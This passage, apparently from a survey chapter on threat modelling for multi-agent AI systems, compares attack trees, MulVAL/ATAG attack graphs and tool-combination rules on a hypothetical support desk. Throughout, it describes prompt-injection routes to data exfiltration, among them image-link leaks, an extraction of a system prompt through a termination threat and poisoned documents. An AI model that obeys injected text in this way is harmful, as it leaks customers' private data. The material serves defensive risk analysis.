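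The developer could run the agent's commands in a sandbox, a closed-off environment (here a Docker container) with no network access. The agent could then no longer use a command to send the records to a website. But the tool that sends messages runs outside the container, so the agent could still email the records. It could also reply to the developer on Telegram with an image link whose web address contains the records. Telegram fetches such images automatically, so the attacker would receive the records without anyone clicking the link. The score stays at 9 because the easiest way to get the records out is as easy as before.

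| Controls | Manipulating the agent | Getting the data out | Risk score |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | High | High | 9 |
| Sandbox without network access | High | High | 9 |
| Sandbox, approved email recipients only, and data-carrying links removed from replies | High | Low | 3 |

The score falls to 3 only when the developer restricts both of the remaining exits. Under MATRA's rules, restricting email alone would leave the score at 9, because the Telegram image would still work. The rating for manipulating the agent stays high throughout, since reading customers' emails is part of the agent's job.

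Van hamme and colleagues produced the scores by rating a modelled system, not by running these attacks. The reasoning about the exits is still useful because it depends on where each tool runs, which a developer can check. The sandbox closes one exit, but the score does not change because it reflects only the easiest attack. In MATRA, the analyst therefore also looks at all the workable vectors.

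The support desk has the same weakness. Even if the company let Sender mail only the customer's own addresses, an outsider could still get the data through the public help page.

### A damaging mistake with no attacker

MATRA also covers accidents. In another OpenClaw case, the developer asks the agent to cancel all unpaid bookings more than 90 days old. The agent writes a valid database command but leaves out the unpaid condition. The command cancels paid bookings too, customers receive false cancellation notices, and the payment system tries to refund them.

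This tree also has two objectives. The agent has to make a harmful mistake, which Van hamme and colleagues rate as moderately likely, and the mistake has to change the data, which is highly likely because the agent can write to the database. The score is the lower likelihood (moderate, 2) times the impact (high, 3), which is 6. If the agent's database account is read-only, a mistaken command fails and the score drops to 1 × 3 = 3. The sandbox makes no difference because the agent needs access to the database with or without it.

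A read-only account would also stop the agent from doing what the developer asked. For jobs that need changes, Van hamme and colleagues suggest that the database hold each change until a person confirms it.

The starting score of 6 is open to question. The impact ratings for OpenClaw put accidental damage to the database at moderate and deliberate damage at high, but MATRA gives each scenario its worst rating across all threat sources, so the accident counts as high too. With the accident's own rating, the score would start at 4, and the read-only account would reduce it to 2. The account halves the risk under either rating, but a company that acts only on scores of 6 or more would fix the problem only under the high rating.

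### When one step serves several branches

Mauw and Oostdijk allow the same step to appear under several branches, so calculations that add costs can count that step's cost more than once. Suppose Records runs a query only if a recognised member of staff requests it and a manager approves it. To make the request, an attacker can forge it at a cost of 3 or steal a manager's login at a cost of 2. To get the approval, the attacker can use the same stolen login or deceive a manager at a cost of 4.

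The attacker's true cost is 2, because one stolen login passes both checks. An analyst who works up the tree, taking the lower-cost option for each check, counts the login twice and gets 2 + 2 = 4. The minimal attack sets are {stolen login} and {forged request, deceived manager}. The costs and layout come from an abstract example by Lopuhaä-Zwakenberg and colleagues.

Mauw and Oostdijk's original definition counts a repeated step each time it appears, so it would give 4 here. That is correct when the attacker has to do something twice, such as sending a separate mail to each of two agents. The analyst has to decide whether a repeated step must be done more than once.

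Lopuhaä-Zwakenberg and colleagues show that finding the smallest successful attack in a tree with shared steps is NP-hard, so no known method is fast for every large tree. Some scoring rules avoid this difficulty. MATRA's rule only picks the highest or lowest rating, and counting a rating twice doesn't change the result. This rule meets the conditions under which Lopuhaä-Zwakenberg and colleagues prove that working up the tree gives the right result, even with shared steps.

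### When agents call each other in a loop

Suppose the company lets Records send a ticket back to Reader when it needs more information. The analyst, tracing how an outsider's instruction could reach Records, finds that it could come through Reader. It could reach Reader through the inbox, a web page or, now, Records. The analyst then has to trace how it reached Records again, so the tree never ends. Mauw and Oostdijk rule out such cycles and leave them for later work.

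*Discovering, quantifying, and displaying attacks* (Vigo, Nielson and Nielson, 2016) presents a method that generates attack trees automatically from a model of processes that send each other messages. Messages can go round in a loop, so the method needs a way to stop. Before breaking down a sub-goal, it checks whether it is already breaking down the same one, and if so, it drops that option. This removes no attacks from the support desk's tree, and the eight sets stay the same. Records can send the instruction back to Reader only if Records already has it, and the steps that got it there are enough for the attack.

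The check must cover only the current branch. If the analyst refused to break down any sub-goal that had already appeared anywhere in the tree, a second branch that depended on Reader would end too early and its attacks would be incomplete. Vigo and colleagues reject this global stopping rule because it gives wrong results.

The analyst also has to label sub-goals carefully. In the earlier example of a loop that the harm depends on, Reader handles the same text twice, first as mail from an outsider and then as mail from the desk's own address. If the analyst labels both sub-goals "Reader has the instruction", the check will treat the second as a repeat and cut out a real attack. Separate labels for text from outsiders and text from the desk prevent this.

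Loops are harder to handle when the analyst wants to calculate probabilities. *Cyclic Bayesian Attack Graphs* (2020), which studies loops in a related kind of diagram, finds that only some can be left out of the calculation without changing the result.

### When the order of steps matters

An ordinary AND does not specify the order of its steps. If Sender posts a courier's notice on the help page and Records then looks up a customer, the agents have used both post_web and query_customers, but no private data has left the system. It would leave only if Records looked up the customer first and Sender then posted the result.

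*Attack Trees with Sequential Conjunction* (2015) adds a third way to join branches, called SAND (sequential AND), which requires the attacker to complete the branches in a given order to reach the goal. Replacing the AND at the top of the support desk's tree with a SAND turns the eight sets into eight ordered sequences, which again match the eight misuse paths.

*Where Do LLM-based Systems Break?* (Nagaraja and Bahsi, 2026) uses SAND throughout its trees for a healthcare assistant that can call outside tools. In each attack, certain conditions must hold before the attacker can do anything harmful. In a simplified tree for leaking health records, the attacker first gains control of what reaches the model, either as a malicious user or by intercepting messages, and then injects a prompt. Separating these steps helps in choosing defences. For instance, stronger login checks make it harder to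 gain that control, while prompt filters make the attack harder for someone who already has it.

SAND can also impose too much order. Suppose the harm is identity theft, and the thief needs an address from the database and a scanned passport from the files. Records can fetch them in either order, as long as it has both before Sender mails them. Putting all three steps in one SAND would leave out one of the two possible orders. The analyst can instead join the two lookups with an AND and place that inside the SAND. Lopuhaä-Zwakenberg and colleagues handle such cases by describing an attack as a set of steps and a list of which steps must finish before others start. They know of no efficient general method for calculating the scores of a tree that has both ordered and shared steps, and leave this as an open problem.

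### What the analyst has to supply

Schneier advises analysts to pass a tree to someone else, who can add what is missing, and to repeat this over months if necessary. He accepts that they may still forget an attack. Van hamme and colleagues say MATRA has the same limit, because a tree can contain only what the analyst knows or the catalogues list. They also point out that the structure makes gaps easier to repair, since when someone discovers a new technique, the analyst can see which objectives it serves and which harms to rate again.

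The ratings also depend on expert judgement. MATRA uses only three grades and records a rating for every vector, so that others can check the ratings. Van hamme and colleagues suggest using test results or operating logs to improve them, and warn that taking the lowest objective may underestimate the risk when several moderately likely attacks interact.

In *ThreatForest*, Leo, Dykyi and colleagues (2026) built a system of language-model agents that reads a program's code and writes attack trees for it. Across seven applications, it produced an average of 12 threats and 240 attack steps per application. A panel of language models scored the trees, threat descriptions and fixes between 0.63 and 0.68 out of 1. Leo and colleagues do not claim that the trees are formally sound, and they say that experts must review them before use. Reviewing 240 steps is probably quicker than writing them, but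 reviewers can spot a bad step more easily than a missing one.

Vigo and colleagues' method is more reliable in this respect because it derives every attack their formal model allows. Someone still has to write the model, and for AI agents that means deciding which instructions each agent might follow.

Van hamme and colleagues have demonstrated MATRA on only one agent, and they expect that systems with several agents may need additions to show how an attack spreads between them. The two handover leaves in the support desk's tree are a simple addition of this kind, but they are hard to rate. In the experiment by Naik and colleagues, whether the same orchestrator leaked data depended on which model ran the agents beneath it, so a single rating for "the orchestrator obeys" would be wrong for one of the two systems. The tree would need a separate leaf for each combination of models, or a new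 rating whenever the company changed any agent's model.

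## Attack graphs, which work forward from what an attacker can reach

While an attack tree works back from a harm the analyst has chosen, an attack graph works forward from what the attacker can do at the start. The analyst writes down these starting capabilities and the general rules by which one gain leads to another, and a program works out everything the attacker can reach and by which steps. For the support desk, the attacker starts as an outsider who can write to the inbox or publish a web page.

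Security engineers developed these graphs for computer networks, where an intruder can take over one machine and use it to attack the next. At first they drew the graphs by hand. *Tools for Generating and Analyzing Attack Graphs* (Sheyner and Wing, 2004) reproduces one from Sandia National Laboratories as an example of the kind that fills a whiteboard from floor to ceiling. Programs now build the graphs. A node can represent either the state of the whole system or a single fact about it.

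### State graphs and logical graphs

In a state graph, each node describes the whole system at one moment, and each arrow is an action that changes it. Sheyner and Wing's model consists of a set of states, the possible actions that lead from one to another, and a starting state. The analyst states a security property, such as "no private data reaches an outsider", and the attack graph is the set of all sequences of actions that break it. Sheyner and Wing find these sequences with model checking, which searches every sequence the model allows. They say that the graph contains every true attack and nothing else. This claim applies to the model, so an action left out of the model can't appear in the graph.

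The number of whole-system states grows quickly. Suppose a thief needs an address and a scanned passport, and Records can fetch them in either order. The state graph has four nodes (neither document, the address only, the passport only, both) and two paths from neither to both. With ten documents that can be fetched in any order, it would have 2¹⁰ = 1,024 nodes and 10! = 3,628,800 paths.

In a logical graph, a node is one fact, such as "Records has the address", so ten documents need only ten such nodes. Ou, Boyer and McQueen (2006), in *A Scalable Approach to Attack Graph Generation*, explain the difference by saying that a state graph illustrates "how the attack can happen" and a logical graph "why the attack can happen". Their definition has three kinds of node:

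- **Given facts** describe the system, for example that Sender has the tool send_mail.
- **Derived facts** describe what the attacker can gain, for example that Sender has private data. One of them is the attacker's goal.
- **Rule nodes** each stand for one use of a rule to derive a fact.

Arrows run from each derived fact to the rule nodes that produce it, and from each rule node to the facts it depends on. A rule node works like an AND in an attack tree, because all the facts it depends on must hold. A derived fact works like an OR, because any one of its rule nodes is enough. Ou, Boyer and McQueen call their graph a special case of Schneier's attack trees, though in their graph each fact has a single node, however many rules use it.

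### The assumption that an attacker never loses anything

A logical graph doesn't record when each fact was true, which causes no trouble if facts stay true once they become true. *Scalable, Graph-Based Network Vulnerability Analysis* (Ammann, Wijesekera and Kaushik, 2002) made this assumption explicit and called it monotonicity. Under it, nothing an attacker does prevents them from doing anything else. No step can require that something is *not* the case, and the order in which the attacker gains things doesn't affect what they can eventually reach.

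Ammann and colleagues knew of attacks that break the assumption. In port forwarding, an attacker sends traffic through an intermediate machine and uses up one of its free ports, so a second attack can't use that port. They argue that a clever attacker can switch the same port back and forth. Another attack, "code green", repairs the vulnerability it exploited, which keeps other intruders out but doesn't hinder the one already inside. They do not model an attacker who gets caught. Their laboratory had been describing attacks in this way for over a year and had found none that fitted the assumption worse than these two, though they accept that this is no guarantee.

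An attacker loses control of AI agents more easily than of compromised computers. An instruction in Reader's working memory may vanish when the ticket closes, and an agent that obeyed it once may refuse it the next time. A company can also deliberately remove capabilities that the attacker was using. Suppose it blocks Sender from using post_web for a ticket once Reader has opened an outside web page for that ticket. Paths 6 and 8 then become impossible because both use fetch_page and post_web, but a graph that relies on the no-loss assumption would still contain them.

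Ignoring losses can only add paths, so the error is safe when the analyst is listing them. But the analyst can't use such a graph to check whether the restriction on post_web works. A state graph would work for that, because each node can record whether the tool is still available.

### How MulVAL derives new facts

MulVAL is a program that builds logical attack graphs. Its original version, described in *MulVAL* (Ou, Govindavajhala and Appel, 2005), combined 24 general rules with facts from scanners that check each computer for known flaws. In a test on a small network with about seven hundred users, the scanner found four flaws on the workstations. MulVAL found that only one of them let an outside attacker reach users' files, because the other three required access to the workstation, which only trusted users had. After the administrators repaired that one flaw, MulVAL found no remaining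 violation of their policy, even with the other three in place.

MulVAL's facts and rules are in Datalog, a simple logic language. In the same notation, eight facts describe the support desk:

```
entry(reader, read_inbox).
entry(reader, fetch_page).
private(records, query_customers).
private(records, read_files).
exit(sender, send_mail).
exit(sender, post_web).
passes(reader, records).
passes(records, sender).
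```

Four rules are enough to derive the leak. The sign `:-` means "if", a comma means "and", and a capital letter can stand for any agent, tool or thing:

```
R1  has(A, instruction) :- entry(A, T).
R2  has(A, data) :- has(A, instruction), private(A, T).
R3  has(B, X) :- has(A, X), passes(A, B).
R4  leaked :- has(A, instruction), has(A, data), exit(A, T).
```

R1 lets an agent with an entry tool receive the outsider's instruction. R2 lets an agent with the instruction and a private-data tool get private data. R3 lets an agent pass on whatever it has, and R4 lets an agent with the instruction, the data and an exit tool send the data out. The rules include the worst-case assumption that every agent obeys and relays the instruction.

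The program applies the rules to the facts, adds whatever follows, and repeats until nothing new follows.

| Round | New facts | Rule |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Reader has the instruction | R1 |
| 2 | Records has the instruction | R3 |
| 3 | Records has private data; Sender has the instruction | R2; R3 |
| 4 | Sender has private data | R3 |
| 5 | Private data has leaked | R4 |
| 6 | None, so the program stops | |

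These rounds follow the layer-by-layer method of Ammann and colleagues. MulVAL's engine works in a different order and stores each answer instead of recomputing it, but derives the same facts. The process always ends because a finite set of agents, tools and things allows only a finite number of facts.

The finished graph has 8 given facts, 6 derived facts and 9 rule nodes. It contains all eight misuse paths, because three of the derived facts can each be derived in two ways.

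An analyst can also use the graph to choose defences. A blocking set is a set of steps or tools whose removal stops every misuse path to a given harm. The support desk's blocking sets are easy to see from its attack tree, but the smallest ones are harder to find in larger graphs. *Two Formal Analyses of Attack Graphs* proves that finding the smallest set of defences is equivalent to the minimum hitting set problem, which is to pick as few items as possible so that every set in a collection contains at least one of them. No known method solves every large case quickly, but the paper also gives a faster approximate method.

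MulVAL can also test the effect of flaws that nobody has found yet. The administrator adds a hypothetical flaw as a fact and checks whether the network still meets its policy. Ou and colleagues used the program to test every pair of software products this way.

The same technique works for agents if the analyst adds to each of R2, R3 and R4 the condition that agent A complies with injected instructions. The analyst can then suppose that one, two or all three agents comply. In the support desk, the leak follows only if all three do. If the company let Reader pass tickets directly to Sender as well, all three would still have to comply, because only Records can fetch private data. But if Reader had a private-data tool, the leak would follow even if only Reader and Sender complied.

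### What a loop does to the graph

When agents call each other in a loop, an analyst drawing an attack tree needs a special rule to stop it from growing forever, but a program that derives facts stops without one. Suppose the company lets Records send tickets back to Reader, which adds the fact `passes(records, reader)`. The program then derives one new fact, that Reader has private data. Every other fact it derives through the loop is already on the list, so it stops as before.

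The graph now contains circles, because Reader and Records can each have the instruction if the other has it. In their 2006 paper, Ou and colleagues warn against deleting whichever arrow closes a circle. Which arrow that is can depend on the order in which the search visits the facts, and the deleted arrow may belong to a real attack.

Ou and colleagues propose a test for each arrow. If the arrow means that fact X depends on fact Y, the program removes X and checks whether it can still derive Y. If it can't, the arrow is useless. Without "Reader has the instruction", the program can't derive "Records has the instruction", so it can delete the arrow from Reader's fact to Records' fact. The opposite arrow has to stay, because Reader can still get the instruction from the inbox without Records. They left implementing the test for later work.

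### ATAG, which applies MulVAL to AI agents

*ATAG* (Gandhi, Shukla and colleagues, preprint, June 2025) extended MulVAL to systems of AI agents. The analyst describes the agents and how they connect. ATAG looks up the known weaknesses of each agent's language model in a database, MulVAL builds the graph, and a final module lists and scores the attack paths. The facts given to MulVAL cover most of what an analyst would put in an inventory.

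| Fact in ATAG | What it records | Example in the support desk |
|---|---|---|
| inputAgent, outputAgent | Which agents take in users' requests and give the final output | Sender gives the final output |
| execCode | A tool that an agent has | Records has query_customers |
| hacl | A direct channel between two agents | Reader passes tickets to Records |
| dataFlow | An indirect channel, such as a shared store | None |
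| externalInteraction | Contact with an outside system | Reader gets mail from a mail server |
| llmEngine | The language model behind an agent | The model that runs Reader |
| vulExists | An attack known to work on a model | The model obeys text in a mail |
| missingGuardrail | A safeguard that an agent lacks | Nothing filters Reader's input |

The facts about channels also record the medium, which can be temporary memory, memory that lasts between runs, or one agent's output passed directly to another as input.

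Gandhi and colleagues built the database because they knew of no standard list of language-model weaknesses like those for ordinary software. At publication, it had 44 records covering 37 model versions, drawn from three papers and their own attacks. Each record gives the attack, the model version, the tools involved and what they may read or write, the damage, the severity, and the success rate if the source reports one. One record describes an attack on a version of Llama 3 that used a poisoned document in its searchable store and succeeded 64% of the time. Another, which has no success rate, describes how Gandhi and colleagues got gpt-4o-mini to reveal its system prompt, the developer's standing instructions to the model.

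The 44 records cover 37 versions, an average of less than 1.2 per version. ATAG's rules need a matching vulExists fact at every step, so an agent whose model has no record looks safe in the graph, even if nobody has ever attacked that model. An analyst could avoid this by adding hypothetical weaknesses, as MulVAL's users can for ordinary software.

### The two test systems

Gandhi and colleagues tried ATAG on two systems that ran entirely on gpt-4o-mini. The first was a trip planner with three agents. City Selection extracts the destination, dates and interests from a traveller's request, Travel Research looks for hotels and sights, and Itinerary Generation writes the plan. In the attack, someone adds a line to the request telling the system to prefer a certain travel blog. The blog contains hidden text recommending a place the attacker chose, and the finished plan sends the traveller there.

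MulVAL derives this attack in three steps:

1. **City Selection is vulnerable to prompt injection.** It takes in users' requests and runs on gpt-4o-mini, the database lists gpt-4o-mini as open to injected links, and nothing filters the agent's input.
2. **Travel Research is vulnerable to excessive agency,** which means that it can do more than its job requires. This follows from step 1, a channel from City Selection, the agent's model, that model's weakness to malicious outside contact, and the agent's access to the internet.
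3. **Itinerary Generation is vulnerable to misinformation.** This follows from step 2, a channel from Travel Research, the agent's model, that model's weakness to crafted web content, and the agent's role in giving the final output.

Nothing further follows, so the graph is complete. It has twelve given facts, three rule nodes and three derived facts.

The second system answers email. An Orchestrator assigns work to four other agents. Fetcher gets the mail, Categorizer sorts it by type, Prioritizer ranks it by urgency, and Drafter writes and sends the replies. The attacker first sends an email that threatens the agent with termination and demands its instructions. Categorizer includes its own instructions in its output, and Drafter emails them to the attacker. The attacker then sends a second email, disguised as an urgent task, asking for recent emails with words such as "Confidential" in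 the subject line. Drafter finds them and replies with their subjects, senders and opening words.

ATAG's graph for this attack has six derived facts: prompt injection at Orchestrator, malicious mail at Fetcher, two failures at Categorizer (giving in to the threat and sorting the mail wrongly), and two leaks at Drafter (first of instructions, then of data).

### Whether ATAG can find unknown attacks

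Gandhi and colleagues conclude that ATAG captured all the vulnerabilities and attack paths they had demonstrated. But they wrote the rules for the attacks they staged; for example, the rule for "stressful manipulation" corresponds to the threatening email. Recovering the staged attacks shows that MulVAL can represent attacks on agents, but gives little evidence about whether ATAG would find an attack nobody had thought of.

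ATAG's rules for data leakage derive none of the support desk's eight paths, although the desk can leak data in much the same way as the email responder. The rules follow the email responder link by link, and they require the second link to be an agent that fetches mail and takes work from another agent. Reader fetches the desk's mail, but no other agent gives it work. Sender also deals with a mail server, but it passes nothing on, and the rules require at least one more agent after the one that handles the mail.

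The original MulVAL rules are more general. They describe attack methods, such as planting a Trojan horse in a shared program, and particular flaws are supplied separately as facts, so one rule can cover flaws discovered after Ou and colleagues wrote it. R1 to R4 are also general, though they too come from someone who already knew the eight paths. They would miss the leak that starts when an employee uploads a shifted column of email addresses, because none of them covers errors. It would be fairer to test any set of rules on a system in which a different team had found the attacks.

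Another problem is that ATAG derives the data leak in the email responder only if the instructions have already leaked. The first email did help the attacker plan the second, but another attacker might guess the instructions well enough to skip the first email. If the company stopped attackers from extracting the instructions, the data leak would disappear from the graph, but the second email might still work.

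Tools also affect an ATAG graph less than the list of facts suggests, because none of the printed rules uses execCode. Taking read_files away from Records, for example, would not change the graph. The printed facts also contain mistakes. The trip planner's last agent appears as both itineraryGen and itineraryGeneration, which Datalog would treat as two different agents. The email responder's facts omit the model behind Categorizer, and neither of Categorizer's two failures can be derived without it. Both published graphs contain the affected steps, so the mistakes are probably only in the printed version.

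### How ATAG lists and scores paths

To list the paths, ATAG starts from every rule whose conditions are all given facts. It then extends each path with every rule that uses the path's latest result, until no path can grow. The printed procedure never checks whether a path repeats a fact.

This causes no problems with ATAG's own rules, because none of them can lead back to an earlier result, but a general rule such as R3 can. If Records could send tickets back to Reader, the procedure would loop between the two forever. It could avoid this by not extending a path to a fact already on it. As with attack trees, the analyst would then need separate labels for outsiders' text and the desk's own text.

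The procedure also takes apart steps that belong together. The data leak in the email responder needs all five of the earlier results, but ATAG's procedure would list four chains:

- Injection at Orchestrator → data leak
- Injection at Orchestrator → instructions leak → data leak
- Injection at Orchestrator → malicious mail at Fetcher → wrong sorting → data leak
- Injection at Orchestrator → malicious mail at Fetcher → Categorizer gives in to the threat → instructions leak → data leak

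Under ATAG's rules, the attack requires all of the chains. An analyst who saw the shortest one might mistake it for a complete two-step attack that doesn't involve Fetcher or Categorizer.

A related problem is that ATAG's scoring can count the same step several times, the same mistake as counting a stolen login twice in an attack tree. ATAG multiplies the scores of all a rule's conditions, and where several rules lead to the same result, it uses the highest-scoring one. The injection at Orchestrator starts all four chains, so its score enters the final product four times. If the injection worked half the time and every other step always worked, the whole attack would succeed half the time, but ATAG would score it at 0.5⁴ = 0.0625.

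ATAG also scores individual agents by multiplying each agent's number of connections by the success rates of attacks on its model. In the support desk, Records has two connections to other agents and Sender has one. If both ran on the same model, Records would score twice as high, even though the data leaves through Sender. The number of connections is only a rough guide to how far a compromise could spread.

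Gandhi and colleagues left larger systems to future work. The bigger of their two examples has five agents.

### Later tools

Some later tools build the graph from the system itself, so the analyst doesn't have to describe it by hand. *AgentFlow* (2026) reads an agent program's code. It reports a risk when text from a prompt can reach an agent, the agent can call a sensitive tool, and the agent's data can end up in what it sends to that tool. It can follow the text through several agents in a row. For the support desk, one report might be "inbox, Sender, send_mail". This report would include the start and end of two paths but not the tool that supplied the private data, so the analyst would still have to look for that tool.

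*X-AgentRed* (2026) builds a graph of tools for testing personal assistants that connect to several services. It records what each tool needs, what it produces and what harm could result. An arrow from one tool to another means that the first tool's result can provide at least part of what the second needs. Each path is therefore a candidate for testing, and the same sequence of tools may be harmful only in some situations.

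ATAG's rules all describe attacks that pass false or harmful text from agent to agent. *From Agent Failure Paths to Quantified Residual Risk* (2026) covers other failures, including late or missing messages. It models a system as seven fixed layers and defines which failures can spread from one layer to another.

The rules are still a weak point. *Automating Attack Graph Construction for Agentic Pentesting* (2026) uses language models to help build MulVAL graphs for penetration testing, in which testers try to break into a system with its owner's permission. It leaves the accuracy of MulVAL rules written by language models to future work. A wrong or missing rule can affect every graph that MulVAL builds. *Thinking in Graphs* (2026), also about penetration testing, adds to the graph as a testing agent explores the network, without listing every possible state first.

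### Comparing scoring rules on the support desk

Once the company knows the paths, it may want a single number for the risk of a leak. Suppose tests have shown how likely an attacker is to succeed when trying to use each tool.

| Step | Easier tool | Harder tool |
|---|---|---|
| Reader takes in the instruction | read_inbox, 0.5 | fetch_page, 0.2 |
| Records gets private data | query_customers, 0.9 | read_files, 0.4 |
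| Sender lets the data out | send_mail, 0.8 | post_web, 0.3 |

Different scoring rules turn these six numbers into very different results.

| Scoring rule | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Best single path | 0.5 × 0.9 × 0.8 | 0.36 |
| Lowest of the three best chances | Lowest of 0.5, 0.9 and 0.8 | 0.5 |
| Chance that some path works, with independent steps | 0.6 × 0.94 × 0.86 | 0.485 |
| Chance that some path works, with the eight paths wrongly treated as independent | 1 − (0.64 × 0.865 × … × 0.976) | 0.677 |
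| ATAG's rule, on the graph from R1 to R4 | 0.5 × (0.5 × 0.9) × 0.8 | 0.18 |

Path 1 is the best single path, and an attacker who can try only that path has a 0.36 chance of success. MATRA's rule, applied here to numbers instead of grades, takes the lowest of the three best chances. This gives 0.5 because entry is the hardest step. The result is useful for ranking risks, but it isn't the probability of a leak because the other two steps can also fail.

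To find the chance that at least one path works, the analyst first calculates the chance that each step succeeds. Entry fails only if both tools fail, which has a chance of 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.4, so it succeeds with a chance of 0.6. In the same way, Records gets data with a chance of 1 − (0.1 × 0.6) = 0.94, and Sender lets it out with a chance of 1 − (0.2 × 0.7) = 0.86. The analyst then multiplies these three chances to get 0.485.

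The figure of 0.677 comes from calculating a probability for each of the eight paths and combining them as if the paths were independent. But each tool is part of four paths. If read_inbox fails, Paths 1 to 4 all fail together, yet the calculation treats this as four unrelated failures. Adding the eight probabilities is even worse, since the total is 1.001 and a probability cannot exceed 1.

ATAG's rule gives 0.18, half the score of the best path, because the 0.5 for read_inbox counts twice. Under R4, Sender needs both the instruction and the data, and both depend on Reader having taken in the instruction.

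The choice of rule also affects which defences look worthwhile. If the company removed fetch_page, the best path would stay at 0.36 and the lowest of the three best chances would stay at 0.5, because neither figure depends on fetch_page, the harder tool. The chance that some path works would fall from 0.485 to 0.404, a benefit that a company looking only at the best path would miss.

The attacker's chance of success also depends on the options available. *Two Formal Analyses of Attack Graphs* calculates this chance by treating an attack as a series of choices with uncertain results (a Markov decision process). This suits an attacker who sees one attempt fail and then tries another. In the support desk, the attacker's chance of success is 0.36 with only Path 1 available and 0.485 with one try at each tool, and more attempts would raise it further.

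Even 0.485 depends on the steps being independent. If the same model runs all three agents, a wording that gets past one may well get past the others. With only the six chances known, the result could be anywhere between 0.2 and 0.7. At the low end, the harder tools in each step work only when the easier ones do, so the three steps fail 50%, 10% and 20% of the time. If no two steps ever fail on the same attempt, these failures add up to 80% of attempts, and 20% succeed. At the high end, the two entry tools never succeed on the same attempt, so entry works 70% of the time, and at least one private-data tool and one exit tool always work. To narrow the range, the company would have to test the three agents together and count how often data gets out, as Naik and colleagues did with their system.

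## Harmful combinations of tools that are harmless alone

The company allows each tool call on the support desk's eight misuse paths. An attack graph shows the leak because someone has written rules that connect these calls. An analyst can also start from the tools, sort them by what each could contribute to a harm, and look for dangerous combinations.

### What makes a combination harmful

A combination harm is a harm that comes from two or more tool calls, all of them permitted, with an overall result that nobody authorised. Calls c₁, c₂, …, cₙ, with n at least 2, cause a combination harm h if:

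- each call passes every check that looks only at that call;
- h follows from all the calls together, and none of them can drop out;
- nobody entitled to authorise h has done so.

The last condition separates a harmful combination from ordinary work. When a customer asks for a copy of her own bill, the desk uses read_inbox, query_customers and send_mail in the same order as in Path 1. The two cases differ in whose data the desk sends and who asked for it.

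Tool calls that are harmless alone can combine to destroy data as well as leak it. *STAC* (Li, He and colleagues, 2025) describes a user who asks an agent to compress an important document, then to delete the original as a duplicate, and finally to clear out all compressed files. If the agent deletes an original only when a copy exists, it takes all three calls to destroy the document. None of them brings in text from an outsider or sends data out.

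### Listing combinations by role

In enumeration by role, the analyst first labels each tool as entry, private-data or exit, as in the support desk's inventory. A tool can have several labels or none. The analyst then lists every role assignment, which is a choice of one tool for each role. With E entry tools, P private-data tools and X exit tools, there are E × P × X role assignments.

The inventory's labels for the support desk give 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 role assignments, which match the eight misuse paths. This match depends on giving each tool only one label. *The lethal trifecta for AI agents* (Willison, 2025) points out that a tool for reading email can bring in an attacker's instructions as well as private messages, and that any tool that can make a web request can send data out. By that standard, two of the desk's tools need a second label.

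| Tool | Label in the inventory | Additional label |
|---|---|---|
| read_inbox | Entry | Private-data, because customers' mail is private |
| fetch_page | Entry | Exit, because a web address can contain data |
| query_customers | Private-data | None |
| read_files | Private-data | None |
| send_mail | Exit | None |
| post_web | Exit | None |

There are now 2 × 3 × 3 = 18 role assignments. Four would require Records to pass customer data back to Reader for fetch_page to send out, but the desk has no channel in that direction. The other 14 are the eight known paths and six new ones that leak customers' mail, a different kind of private data. Two of those six use only Reader's tools, so an outsider who gets an instruction to Reader could obtain other customers' mail without involving Records or Sender.

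In this example, two extra role labels revealed a weakness that the three-agent route had hidden, but multiplying the labels also produced four combinations that cannot happen.

### Rules against having all three roles

Willison calls the three roles together the "lethal trifecta" and advises people who combine tools themselves never to give an agent all three. He distrusts products that claim to detect 95% of attacks, because he considers that a failing grade in web security. He notes that companies usually fixed such leaks in their own products by blocking the route by which data left, but they can't do this for a user who connects other tools.

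Meta's Rule of Two, from October 2025, is similar but broader. Within one session, an agent should have no more than two of these properties:

- It processes input that could come from an attacker.
- It has access to private data or sensitive systems.
- It can change something or communicate externally.

A person or another reliable check has to approve what an agent does if it needs all three. The rule covers changes as well as messages, so it applies to the destroyed document if the company treats the user as a possible attacker. The lethal trifecta does not apply because nothing leaves the system.

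Both rules can fail when an analyst applies them to one agent at a time. According to the inventory's labels, Reader, Records and Sender each have only one of the three properties, so each passes, even though the desk as a whole has all three. If the analyst also counts what agents receive from each other, Sender has all three, because it gets text that an outsider may have written, gets private data from Records, and can send mail.

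An attack on Google's programming tool Antigravity divided the harmful steps between two agents. According to Willison's *21 posts tagged "lethal-trifecta"*, the security company PromptArmor used a doctored web page to make the main agent collect passwords and code. A second agent, which operated a browser, then sent them to the attacker's site by visiting it.

The most practical objection to these rules is that useful systems often need all three roles. To answer a question about a bill, the support desk has to read the customer's mail, look up the account and send a reply. Under the Rule of Two, staff would have to approve replies. This removes some of the benefit of using agents, and it works only if staff read what they approve.

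The rules also allow some harmful combinations. An outsider's web page could make the desk post a false delivery notice on the public help page. This requires an entry tool and an exit tool but no private data. The leak that starts with a shifted column of email addresses involves no attacker. An analyst who checked only for the full triple would miss both.

Toxic flow analysis, which the security company Invariant Labs introduced in 2025, adds the possible order of calls. The analyst or a program draws a graph of which tool calls can follow which, and marks the tools that bring in untrusted content, return sensitive data or send data out. A flow is toxic if it connects these tools in a dangerous way. For the support desk, this would remove the four impossible combinations, because no arrow leads from Records back to Reader. It helps much less with a single agent that can call any tool at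 any time, because the graph then rules out very little.

### A census of 12,230 tools

Zhao, Hou and colleagues (2025), in *Parasites in the Toolchain*, labelled tools by role on a large scale. They studied the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for connecting language models to tools. In MCP, a server is a program that offers one or more tools, and a user can connect an agent to several servers by unrelated developers. Zhao and colleagues collected 1,360 servers with 12,230 tools from two public directories and an open-source list. They then worked in three stages:

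1. **Description.** They connected to each server and saved the name, description and expected inputs of every tool.
2. **Labelling.** A language model read all the tools on a server together and proposed roles for them. Three reviewers checked its proposals and settled disagreements by majority vote. This left 5,666 tools that might be risky.
3. **Testing.** They had an agent call the tools and, where possible, used planted data to see whether each tool really brought in outside text, returned private data or sent data out. A model read the logs, and three reviewers checked its conclusions. This confirmed 1,062 tools, or 8.7% of the total, on 370 servers.

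| Role | Confirmed tools | Tools with this role only |
|---|---|---|
| Entry | 487 | 472 |
| Private-data | 406 | 391 |
| Exit | 190 | 180 |

Another 19 tools have more than one role, and two of those have all three. One of the two can run any command on the user's computer, so an attacker could use it to fetch a page, read a file and send the file away.

The 4,604 tools that dropped out between labelling and testing may still be harmful. About 30% of the servers needed accounts that Zhao and colleagues could not easily get, some depended on other software that was hard to set up, and several did not run reliably. The confirmed total is therefore probably too low.

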